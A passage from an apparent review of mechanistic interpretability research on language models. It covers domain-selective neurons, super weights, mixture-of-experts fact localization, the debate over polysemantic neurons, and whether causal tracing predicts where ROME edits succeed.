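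For each task, they scored every MLP neuron by attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate a patch's effect, and kept the top 0.1%, or between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

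Suppose a model has 2 million neurons and each list contains 2,000. An overlap of 12.9% then means that two lists share about 460 neurons, and 3.0% means about 120. Two random lists would share about two. So tasks from different domains share far more neurons than chance would produce, but even tasks from the same domain have mostly different ones. Still, when Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into four clusters by overlap alone, the clusters matched the domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

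Overlap doesn't establish that the neurons matter, so the researchers also changed the top neurons for a source task while the model worked on a different target task. For example, as the model computed 666 / 18, they would give its most important neurons for addition the values those neurons have when it computes 486 / 18. The 46 tasks give 46 × 45 = 2,070 combinations of source and target. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

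| Domain | Its neurons altered: loss on its other tasks | Its neurons altered: loss in other domains | Other domains' neurons altered: loss on its tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The 25.9-point average mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has many tasks and so supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the average to about 19 points, compared with 2.4 across domains. Language separates most cleanly in both directions. Social reasoning separates least, and its differences weren't statistically significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146).

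The neurons from other domains are also a better control than random neurons. Every altered set was important for some task, so inert neurons can't explain the small losses across domains.

### Could shared vocabulary explain the result?

Physical tasks mention objects and materials, while social tasks mention people and feelings. Neurons that respond to these words could produce the same clusters even if they played no part in reasoning. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the clustering with four measures of how similar the tasks' prompts are.

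| What the clustering used | Match with the four domains |
| --- | --- |
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings, which represent whole prompts by meaning | 0.39 |
| Word embeddings, which represent single words by meaning | 0.36 |
| Word counts | 0.12 |
| The input embeddings of Qwen2.5-32B | 0.04 |

They also used a regression to test whether two tasks from the same domain overlap more than the similarity of their prompts would predict. The tasks did so under all four measures of prompt similarity. The extra overlap was 0.14 standard deviations after controlling for sentence embeddings, and between 0.38 and 0.47 with the other measures. Similarity of meaning therefore seems to account for part of the pattern, but not all of it.

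These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. The answer to most arithmetic tasks is a number, and seven of the nine physical tasks use one template, in which the model sees two worked examples and then supplies a label such as "floats". Neurons that help the model choose among numbers, or fill in the last line of a template, could be important for several tasks in a domain without performing the reasoning those tasks share. Some of the results suggest that similar answer formats are not the full explanation, since the formal tasks include arithmetic written out in words and code that returns the name of a fruit. A more direct test would keep the reasoning the same and change the form of the answer.

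Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on the smallest standard GPT-2, which can do the language tasks but not the others. It got both members of a pair right 77% of the time for language, but only 3% for formal, 5% for physical and 9% for social reasoning. The three reasoning scores are below chance because GPT-2 tended to prefer the same answer to both versions of a question. The overlap in GPT-2 was 2.67 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was barely significant.

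The researchers conclude that the division appears only when a model can solve the tasks. That fits the data, but GPT-2 differs from the other models in many ways besides ability. It has only 36,864 MLP neurons, so the top 0.1% is about 37 neurons per task, and overlaps between such short lists are noisy. Tracking one large model through training, before and after it learns each kind of task, would separate the effect of ability from that of size.

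### More damage, less selectivity

Choosing a threshold wider than 0.1% gives a less selective result. Han and colleagues varied the threshold in Qwen2.5-32B, giving each domain equal weight.

| Share of neurons altered | Loss within the domain | Loss in other domains | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

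Disabling an ability, rather than just weakening it, causes substantial damage elsewhere. At 5%, the loss in other domains is nearly as large as the loss in the targeted domain at 0.1%.

The size of the loss also depends on how the neurons are altered. The main experiments gave each neuron its value from the other member of the pair, which also supplies evidence for the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered accuracy by 32.9 points within formal reasoning and 19.6 within language. Setting the same neurons to their average values lowered accuracy by only 8.0 and 6.2 points, and by less than 2 points for physical and social reasoning. The damage was still selective, since other domains lost less than 1 point, but most of each ability survived, so "disabled" overstates the effect at this threshold.

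In an example of heavier damage, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature, and zeroed the top 5% of neurons for one domain at a time while it answered. With its language neurons zeroed, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. When the physical reasoning neurons were zeroed instead, it wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions. This is a double dissociation, though it comes from a single question.

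The grammatical errors are much milder than the nonsense that AlKhamissi and colleagues got by removing language units. The studies altered different parts of the models and also defined language differently. Comparing sentences with non-words finds units that are more active when a model processes meaningful text, which almost every task requires. Comparing "The actresses stand" with "The actress stands" finds neurons that help choose a verb form. A model can lose much of its ability to choose verb forms and still reason, but this doesn't show that it could reason without understanding text.

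### Why theory of mind is harder to isolate

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried to find units for reasoning and theory of mind. For reasoning, they compared hard and easy arithmetic, removed the top 1% of units, and checked whether performance dropped more on harder mathematics questions. It did in only three of ten models. For theory of mind, they compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, maps or signs, and found specialized units in only four of ten models.

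A follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), reported more discouraging results. It used the same kinds of comparison to select units in 11 language models and five models that also process images. Removing the selected units did not reliably do more damage than removing random units or those with the lowest activations. On one mathematics benchmark, removing the units with the lowest activations did significantly more damage than removing the selected ones. On all three theory of mind benchmarks, removing units selected with arithmetic reduced accuracy more than removing units selected with stories about beliefs.

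Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier studies had used too few stories. For *On Emergent Social World Models*, they had GPT-5 write 1,400 stories modelled on materials from brain-scanning experiments. In one, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model is asked where Tom will look first. A comparison story describes a printed bus schedule that has gone out of date. The researchers used these stories to select units in 20 models by eight methods, then zeroed up to 1% of each model's units. As a control, they zeroed the same number of units whose activity differed least between the two kinds of story.

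Removing the selected units lowered performance on theory of mind tasks by 0.25, but the advantage over the control was only 0.06. Both numbers are coefficients from a beta regression, a statistical model for outcomes between 0 and 1. With the default settings of the software the researchers used, the coefficients are differences in log-odds, not percentage points:

log-odds = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

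For a model that starts at 70% accuracy, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.85, removing the theory of mind units lowers the log-odds by 0.25, to 0.60, and accuracy to about 64.5%. Removing the control units must have lowered the log-odds by about 0.19, which takes accuracy to about 65.9%. Removing the theory of mind units therefore lowers accuracy by only about 1.4 percentage points more than removing the control units. The difference is fairly secure statistically (the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.11 in log-odds), but removing units that show no preference for stories about minds does roughly three quarters as much damage.

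The advantage over the control varied widely among the eight ways of selecting units. It was 0.49 for the selection based on stories about economic games, with questions about either what a player believed or how much money a player would end up with. It was 0.27 and 0.14 for two selections based on stories about beliefs and desires, and slightly negative for the other five. Without the economic games, the average advantage was less than 0.01.

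The units selected with the economic games weren't specific to theory of mind, either. Removing them also lowered performance on general language benchmarks by 0.36, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.64. In 13 of the models, Tsvilodub and colleagues tested entity tracking, the ability to keep track of which box contains which object. For most selections, including this one, removing the units reduced entity tracking more than any other ability they tested.

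This may be due to the tasks rather than a failure of the method. A model can't work out where Tom will look for his keys without keeping track of where the keys have been, so damage to entity tracking should also damage theory of mind. Tsvilodub and colleagues wanted to know whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which covers irony, hints and other meanings that go beyond the literal words. Removing the selected units lowered pragmatic performance by 0.30, again only slightly more than the control did (a difference of 0.07). This is consistent with the two abilities sharing units, but it is weak evidence for a separate social region.

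### Regions without a place

A brain network consists of patches of neighbouring tissue, which is why a stroke can destroy much of one and spare the others, whereas a "region" in the study by Han and colleagues is a list of neurons. The neurons for all four domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers, and only the language neurons had a substantial presence in the early ones. Neurons within an MLP block have no neighbours, because reordering them along with their weights would not change what the block computes.

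*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes Topo-Omni, a model whose training encourages units with similar responses to lie close together on a simulated sheet of cortex. Localizers then found distinct areas for language, multiple demand and theory of mind. But as Han and colleagues note, the model's developers didn't test whether these areas cause the corresponding behaviour.

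The resemblance to the brain also depends partly on how researchers classify tasks. Han and colleagues assigned each task to the brain network they expected it to engage in people, but many of these tasks have not been tested in a scanner. Hanna and colleagues say the idea of a separate language network is controversial, partly because critics think it relies too heavily on scans.

Han and colleagues nevertheless see the similarity as a clue to why brains are specialized. One theory is that using fewer neurons for each task saves energy, but nothing in a language model's training penalizes active neurons. They suggest that separation instead keeps different computations from interfering with one another. This is plausible, but language models learn from text that people wrote and may pick up some of their divisions from it, so brains and models aren't independent cases in the way that bat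 and bird wings are.

What researchers measure also affects whether the tasks in a domain appear to share a region. Hanna and colleagues compared the connections in circuits for ten tasks in five models. The median overlap was 0.15 between two language tasks (those about grammar or word meaning) and 0.11 between a language task and a reasoning task (one that required reasoning or knowledge). The first figure is about 1.4 times the second, the same overlap ratio that Han and colleagues found when they widened their lists to 5% of neurons. Yet the circuit for one language task did better on other language tasks than on reasoning tasks, so the language circuits had more in common than their overlap suggested.

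Counting neurons can also miss a division between directions, as it did in the tanh networks that Saha and colleagues trained. Ablating sets of neurons separated the same two tasks in networks with a softplus activation function (dissociation index 0.59) but not in the tanh networks (0.00). The 3% overlap between domains in large models therefore doesn't measure how much computation the domains share.

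Even a clean dissociation would not show how the model performs the task. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token before the answer. When a model reads that Ali has just won a competition and is asked how he feels, it may have inferred at an earlier token that he is happy. The neurons at the last token might make that inference, or they might only turn it into the word "joyful". Either way, altering them would lower accuracy. To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter could test the same inference with different answer words, or patch activations at earlier tokens to see where the inference first appears.

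## How few components can carry a behaviour?

In the experiments on four domains, altering the top 0.1% of neurons for a task still meant altering more than a thousand of them. Other researchers have ruined a model by removing a single weight. Other results fall between these extremes. Some features influence an answer without deciding it, and one model often fails to recall a fact after experimenters switch off about twenty of its six thousand experts. However, an experimenter learns little from a small number unless the damage is specific to the behaviour being tested.

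### One weight

An MLP neuron's output vector consists of weights, one for each coordinate of the residual stream. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of these weights in Llama-7B to zero, and the model then produced gibberish. This weight, which they call a super weight, scales what neuron 7003 in layer 2 adds to coordinate 3968 of the stream.

The table gives the model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks and its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a value of 5.67 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.67 equally likely tokens.

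| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other very large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight removed, its main effect restored | 50.1% | 721 |

The super weight matters, even though it isn't the largest weight in the model, because its neuron has a very large activation. The product of the two puts a huge value into one coordinate of the stream, and that value persists through the later layers, at the same position and with the same size whatever the prompt. Yu and colleagues find super weights by running one prompt, looking for a layer where a neuron's activation and a coordinate of the block's output both spike, and taking the weight that connects the two. They found no more than six in any model they examined.

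For the last row of the table, Yu and colleagues removed the weight and then put the huge value back. They estimate that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. But on two of the seven benchmarks, their scores for the restored model match the intact model's to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error. On the other five, the model recovered about 31%. Either way, most of the loss remained, so the weight must also act through smaller contributions at other tokens.

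The collapse is easy to reproduce. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed super weights in five models, using the coordinates from Yu and colleagues, and perplexity rose at least 370-fold in each. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 passages tested, so the spikes don't depend on choosing a particular prompt.

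They also zeroed the two largest weights of this kind in each of five other models, including Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal. But they chose these weights by size, not by activation spikes, and Yu and colleagues had already found that size doesn't reliably identify super weights. The five models may have super weights that Subramanian and colleagues didn't test.

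Mixture-of-experts models seem to vary in how much they depend on a few components. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a very small set of experts that are crucial to these models. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a company blog post, looked for equally important single weights, or super weights. Zeroing the suspected super weights made Qwen3's mixture-of-experts model write nonsense, while three other models still wrote coherent text. In Qwen3, these weights were in the same three experts that the earlier work identified. Wesel suggests that Qwen3's training lets experts specialize more, which would leave fewer substitutes, but didn't test this.

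### Why general collapse is poor evidence of a function

Llama-7B's super weight would pass a test of necessity for naming the cities where landmarks are, but it would also pass one for arithmetic, grammar and nearly everything else. It resembles the 1,560 transistors whose removal stopped all three games on the simulated microprocessor.

Removing the super weight shifts Llama-7B's predictions towards words and punctuation that are common in any text. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Over 500 prompts, Yu and colleagues found that removing the weight made "the" about twice as likely and a comma about ten times as likely.

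Research on the huge values, called massive activations, offers a reason. An attention head's weights over positions must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to collect must still attend somewhere. Many heads then attend to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes massive activations as similar to built-in constants, since they occupy fixed coordinates and hardly change between inputs. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), they don't form if the architecture gives attention an adjustable constant of its own. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) connects massive activations with a few "super neurons", such as neuron 7890 in layer 1. Yu and colleagues list Llama-2-7B's super weight at the same layer and neuron number.

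Such a value, like the constant activation of 5 in the earlier example, carries no information about which landmark the prompt mentions, even though later layers stop working without it.

A benchmark's scoring method can make this general damage look selective. Removing Llama-7B's super weight reduced accuracy from 73.5% to 0.5% on LAMBADA, where the model must produce the last word of a passage, but only from 78.7% to 59.9% on PIQA, where it chooses between two ways of doing an everyday task. This difference doesn't show that the weight matters more for finishing passages than for physical common sense, because guessing scores 50% on PIQA and almost nothing on LAMBADA, and a model can still rank two answers correctly when it gives both a tiny probability. Subramanian and colleagues saw the same pattern in OLMo-7B, whose perplexity rose about 4,400-fold while its accuracy on four-choice science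 questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

### One neuron or one feature

A single neuron can also change what a model says if its activation is pushed far enough. *Neuron Persona Library* pushed the activation of each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, one neuron at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up.

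The strongest interventions added a vector 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. The replies therefore show how a neuron's output vector can affect later layers when it dominates the stream. They aren't evidence that the neuron affects the model's normal answer to this question, and one prompt can't show what the neuron does on others.

Removing a component's ordinary contribution usually has a much smaller effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested this in GPT-2 with sentences like the one about Mary and John. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 9 and looked for features tied to particular names. Each of the 16 names had at least one feature that was strongly active when that name was the right answer and only weakly active when it was the wrong answer.

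Munigety then removed the ten most selective features one at a time. When a feature's own name was the right answer, removing the feature lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67, from a baseline of about 3.8. On other prompts, the logit difference barely changed. The features therefore act selectively, but on average each accounts for less than a fifth of the preference for the right name. Similarly, altering the true/false neurons described earlier weakened the verdict without reversing it.

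Removing fifteen features together lowered the average logit difference from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still got 98.4% of prompts right. Munigety concludes that GPT-2 has redundant pathways for the task. GPT-2's backup heads make this plausible, but the experiment is a weak test. The ten strongest features each support a different name, so removing fifteen may take away only about one relevant feature per prompt. A better test would remove every feature that supports the same name.

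Across the ten features, the more selectively active ones tended to have smaller causal effects (a correlation of −0.56), though ten is a small sample. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the right answer as when he was the wrong one, but removing it caused a drop of only 0.34 logits. The feature for "Jane" had a ratio of only 19, and removing it caused a drop of 1.16 logits.

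The effects also depended on the wording. Munigety changed the sentence to the form "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a note to". The features were still active at 80–90% of their original strength, but removing them caused an average drop of 0.42 logits, compared with 0.89 for the original wording in the same experiment. The strongest attention head kept almost all of its effect. So a feature that reliably predicts which name the model will give may not be a reliable way to change it.

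### Twenty experts out of six thousand

Mixture-of-experts models are already divided into parts, called experts. GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B each have about 6,000 experts, with 128 in each mixture-of-experts layer, and a router sends each token to eight of them per layer. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked whether a model's recall of one fact depends on a few of these experts.

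Models often answer a question correctly in some languages and wrongly in others, and their method uses this difference. They asked each question in 12 to 42 languages and looked for experts that the router used more when the answer was right. To avoid experts needed for every question, they left out the first and last few layers and any expert that was among the most heavily used for many questions. They also subtracted each expert's average use in each language. This left about 20 experts per question in GLM and 17 in Qwen.

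They then prevented the router from choosing these experts and asked the question again. The table shows how many of the originally correct answers became wrong.

| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those identified for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those identified for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The middle row is the more informative control. Switching off the experts for another question did only slightly more harm than switching off random ones. It would have done much more if the experts handled factual questions in general.

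More than half of the correct answers survived, and GLM lost the fact in every language for only 69 of 381 questions, and Qwen for 38 of 325. Bandarkar and colleagues think other experts often take over. About 4% of the wrong answers became right after the ablation, which suggests a model can reach the same fact by another route. The method did much worse on questions that the model answered correctly in more than 80% of languages, and it can't be used on facts that the model recalls in every language. The results are therefore about facts that the models recall in only some languages, which are probably the easiest to disrupt.

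Bandarkar and colleagues also tested the experts in the same languages they had used to select them. Holding back some languages for the final test would show whether the experts support the fact itself or only its recall in the languages used for selection. Pushing the router towards the experts didn't correct wrong answers, possibly because an expert can only use information that earlier layers have put into the residual stream.

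A count of components means little without their size, so whether twenty experts is a small number depends on how large each expert is. The expert layers hold about 95% of GLM's 106 billion weights, and each expert has roughly 17 million. Twenty experts therefore have about 350 million weights, which is only 0.3% of the model but more than the whole of the smallest GPT-2.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

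Neurons are much smaller than experts, so testing them could in principle locate a behaviour more precisely. For years, many researchers doubted that neurons were useful units because so many are polysemantic: they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Superposition is the best-known explanation. Suppose a network has only two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, but needs to represent three concepts. It can give them three directions spaced evenly around a circle:

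A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can read each concept by taking the dot product with its direction and treating negative results as 0. If only A is present, the readings are correct: 1 for A and 0 for B and C. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the concepts interfere with each other, so A and B both read 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more directions than it has dimensions, with much less interference between any two.

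Superposition makes ablation less selective. In this example, setting the first neuron to 0 removes A completely, turning it into (0, 0), but also reduces the readings for B and C from 1 to 0.75. No neuron here represents only one concept, so an experimenter would have to remove a direction instead, and even that would affect the other two concepts.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two neurons could represent two concepts as the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions are perpendicular, so the concepts don't interfere. Finding polysemantic neurons therefore doesn't establish that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

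Earlier evidence was mixed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* trained probes for more than 100 features in seven language models. Early layers used combinations of neurons to represent many features in superposition, while middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for higher-level features.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity arises when neurons come to detect related things. One neuron that detected the letters "iy"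 came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump that also responds weakly to campaign hats counts as having one job if the auditor groups the two together.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) later made measurements that depend less on such judgements. They studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen at each layer and set the rest to zero. This raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from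 random text with 95% accuracy.

A small rise in average loss can hide serious damage to a rare ability. If the intact model's loss is 2.0, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058 per token. If the whole rise came from 1% of tokens, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, making the correct token about 330 times less likely. Ruling this out requires separate tests of particular abilities.

The result also came from only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. Counting its neurons raises the share kept from 7.8% to about 18%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same limit.

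This follow-up then tested 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. This number also rose in the other families of dense models.

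| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Some of the increase may come from the limit itself. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so 2.9% of it allows less absolute damage. That seems unlikely to account for a twentyfold rise. Larger models are sparser in proportion, but explaining one of their predictions neuron by neuron would take more work.

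In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 helps the model name both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output simply makes "John" more likely in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

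These findings don't rule out superposition elsewhere in a model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where there is more need for compression. In the smallest GPT-2, for example, 36,864 neurons write to 768 dimensions. Linsefors doesn't expect it among the neurons too, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Neurons can also be useful units for finding circuits whether or not each has one meaning. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for this as sparse autoencoder features.

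testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a concern about the choice of prompts. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. A neuron with one clear job on ordinary text might do something else on unusual inputs, and an audit of ordinary text wouldn't reveal it.

### Few components per input or few per ability

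Tigges and colleagues kept 320 neurons per layer, choosing a new set at every token. Their result therefore concerns how many neurons a model needs for one prediction. We can't infer from it how many the model needs for an ability such as naming the cities of landmarks, which involves many different predictions.

A single prompt can depend on far fewer neurons than the full set of prompts does. Suppose each landmark prompt depends on 300 neurons, 50 shared by all landmarks and 250 specific to that one. A hundred landmarks then involve 50 + 100 × 250 = 25,050 neurons. Removing the 50 shared neurons might disable the whole ability, while removing the 250 for the Colosseum would affect only the Colosseum. If the prompts shared no neurons, removing a small set would not disable the whole ability, even though each answer depended on few neurons.

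To measure how many components an ability depends on, an experimenter has to choose one set of components, remove that same set on many prompts, and check that other abilities survive. According to research that Munigety cites, some trained safeguards depend on few components even by this test.

Factual recall appears to be much more spread out. Bandarkar and colleagues found that most of the experts they identified for a question were unique to it and were scattered across the layers. But some experts in GLM must have been identified for more than one question, because 381 questions with an average of 20.4 experts each make about 7,800 selections, and the model has only 5,760 experts.

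Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. For a fact about the Colosseum, these might be neurons for Rome, Italy and ancient buildings. An experimenter could understand what each neuron adds and still be unable to remove the fact by silencing one, because the others would continue to support the right answer. Silencing all of them might work, but the neurons for Rome and Italy would also contribute to many other facts, so the experimenter would need to check how many of those the model had lost.

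## Does knowing where a behaviour arises tell you where to change it?

The best-known method for rewriting facts in a model works even in layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact. Researchers designed it on the assumption that the place to edit a fact is where tracing finds it. So even if a local test traces a fact to one MLP block and the result passes its controls, a developer may be able to change the model's answer by editing a different layer.

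### How ROME rewrites a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) and used causal tracing to choose where to edit. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence, then restores activations saved from a run without noise. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

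"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve a fact as they process the last token of the subject's name, and that later attention heads carry the result to the end of the prompt. The paper also conjectures that any of these middle blocks could store any fact equally well.

ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP block, W, as a memory. The activations of the block's neurons form a vector k, called the key, and the block's output, Wk, is the value that the memory returns for that key. Moving the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris takes three steps:

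1. Find the key k\* for "Space Needle" by averaging the neurons' activations at its last token over 50 short, random openings placed before the name.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the originals, so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing.
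3. Change W so that the key k\* returns v\*, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C records how active the neurons are, separately and together, in a sample of Wikipedia text. The edit shifts the output for k\* by v\* − Wk\*. For any other key k, it adds a fraction of the same shift:

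fraction = (C⁻¹k\*) · k / ((C⁻¹k\*) · k\*)

For example, suppose a block has two neurons and k\* = (1, 1). The first neuron is active in much more text than the second, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1), and k\* itself receives the full shift (1.25/1.25 = 1), as intended. A key of (1, 0), which uses only the common neuron, receives 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 of the shift, compared with 0.5 without C. ROME therefore puts most of the change on the rarer neuron, which reduces the effect on other facts.

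The change to W is a rank-one matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the same vector. This leaves a recognisable pattern, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layer.

On a standard set of 10,000 questions, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after ROME. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so getting the desired answer is easy. Stronger evidence for ROME comes from a harder test with deliberately false facts, where its edits carried over to new phrasings and did not change answers about other subjects, while the competing methods failed at one or the other. Meng and colleagues took this as support for their account of where the model stores facts.

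### Editing where the trace is weak

A successful edit in one layer supports that account only if edits in other layers do worse. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), researchers tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They applied ROME in nine different layers, one at a time, and compared two scores for each fact and layer:

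rewrite score = (new answer's probability after the edit − before the edit) / (1 − before the edit)

tracing effect = (right answer's probability with activations restored − with noise) / (without noise − with noise)

The tracing effect is the indirect effect described earlier, divided by the probability that the noise removed.

If tracing showed where to edit, facts with a stronger tracing effect at a layer should be easier to rewrite there. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Tracing located many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside layers 4–9, which ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit.

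Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Nearly all the variation between layers came from the failure of the last layer they tested. The average rewrite score was above 96% in every other layer, so the 94.7% doesn't mean that an edit has to be made in one particular layer to work.

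This also left tracing with very little variation to predict, which could make it look worse than it is. That is much less of a concern in the rest of the study. Across all the editing methods and goals that Hase and colleagues tried, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

The mismatch might have come from comparing different tasks, since ROME inserts a false answer, whereas causal tracing restores a true one. The researchers therefore designed four other editing problems, some of them closer to what tracing does. Their example was a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid.

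| Editing problem | Input | Goal of the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error injection (the original) | Normal | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Make the model give the answer it gives when noise obscures the subject |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noise obscures the subject | Make "Spain" more likely |

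"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested each editing problem with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as tracing, but it added only about 3 points when combined with fine-tuning. Always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. For erasure, where knowing a fact's location would seem most useful, it made almost no difference.

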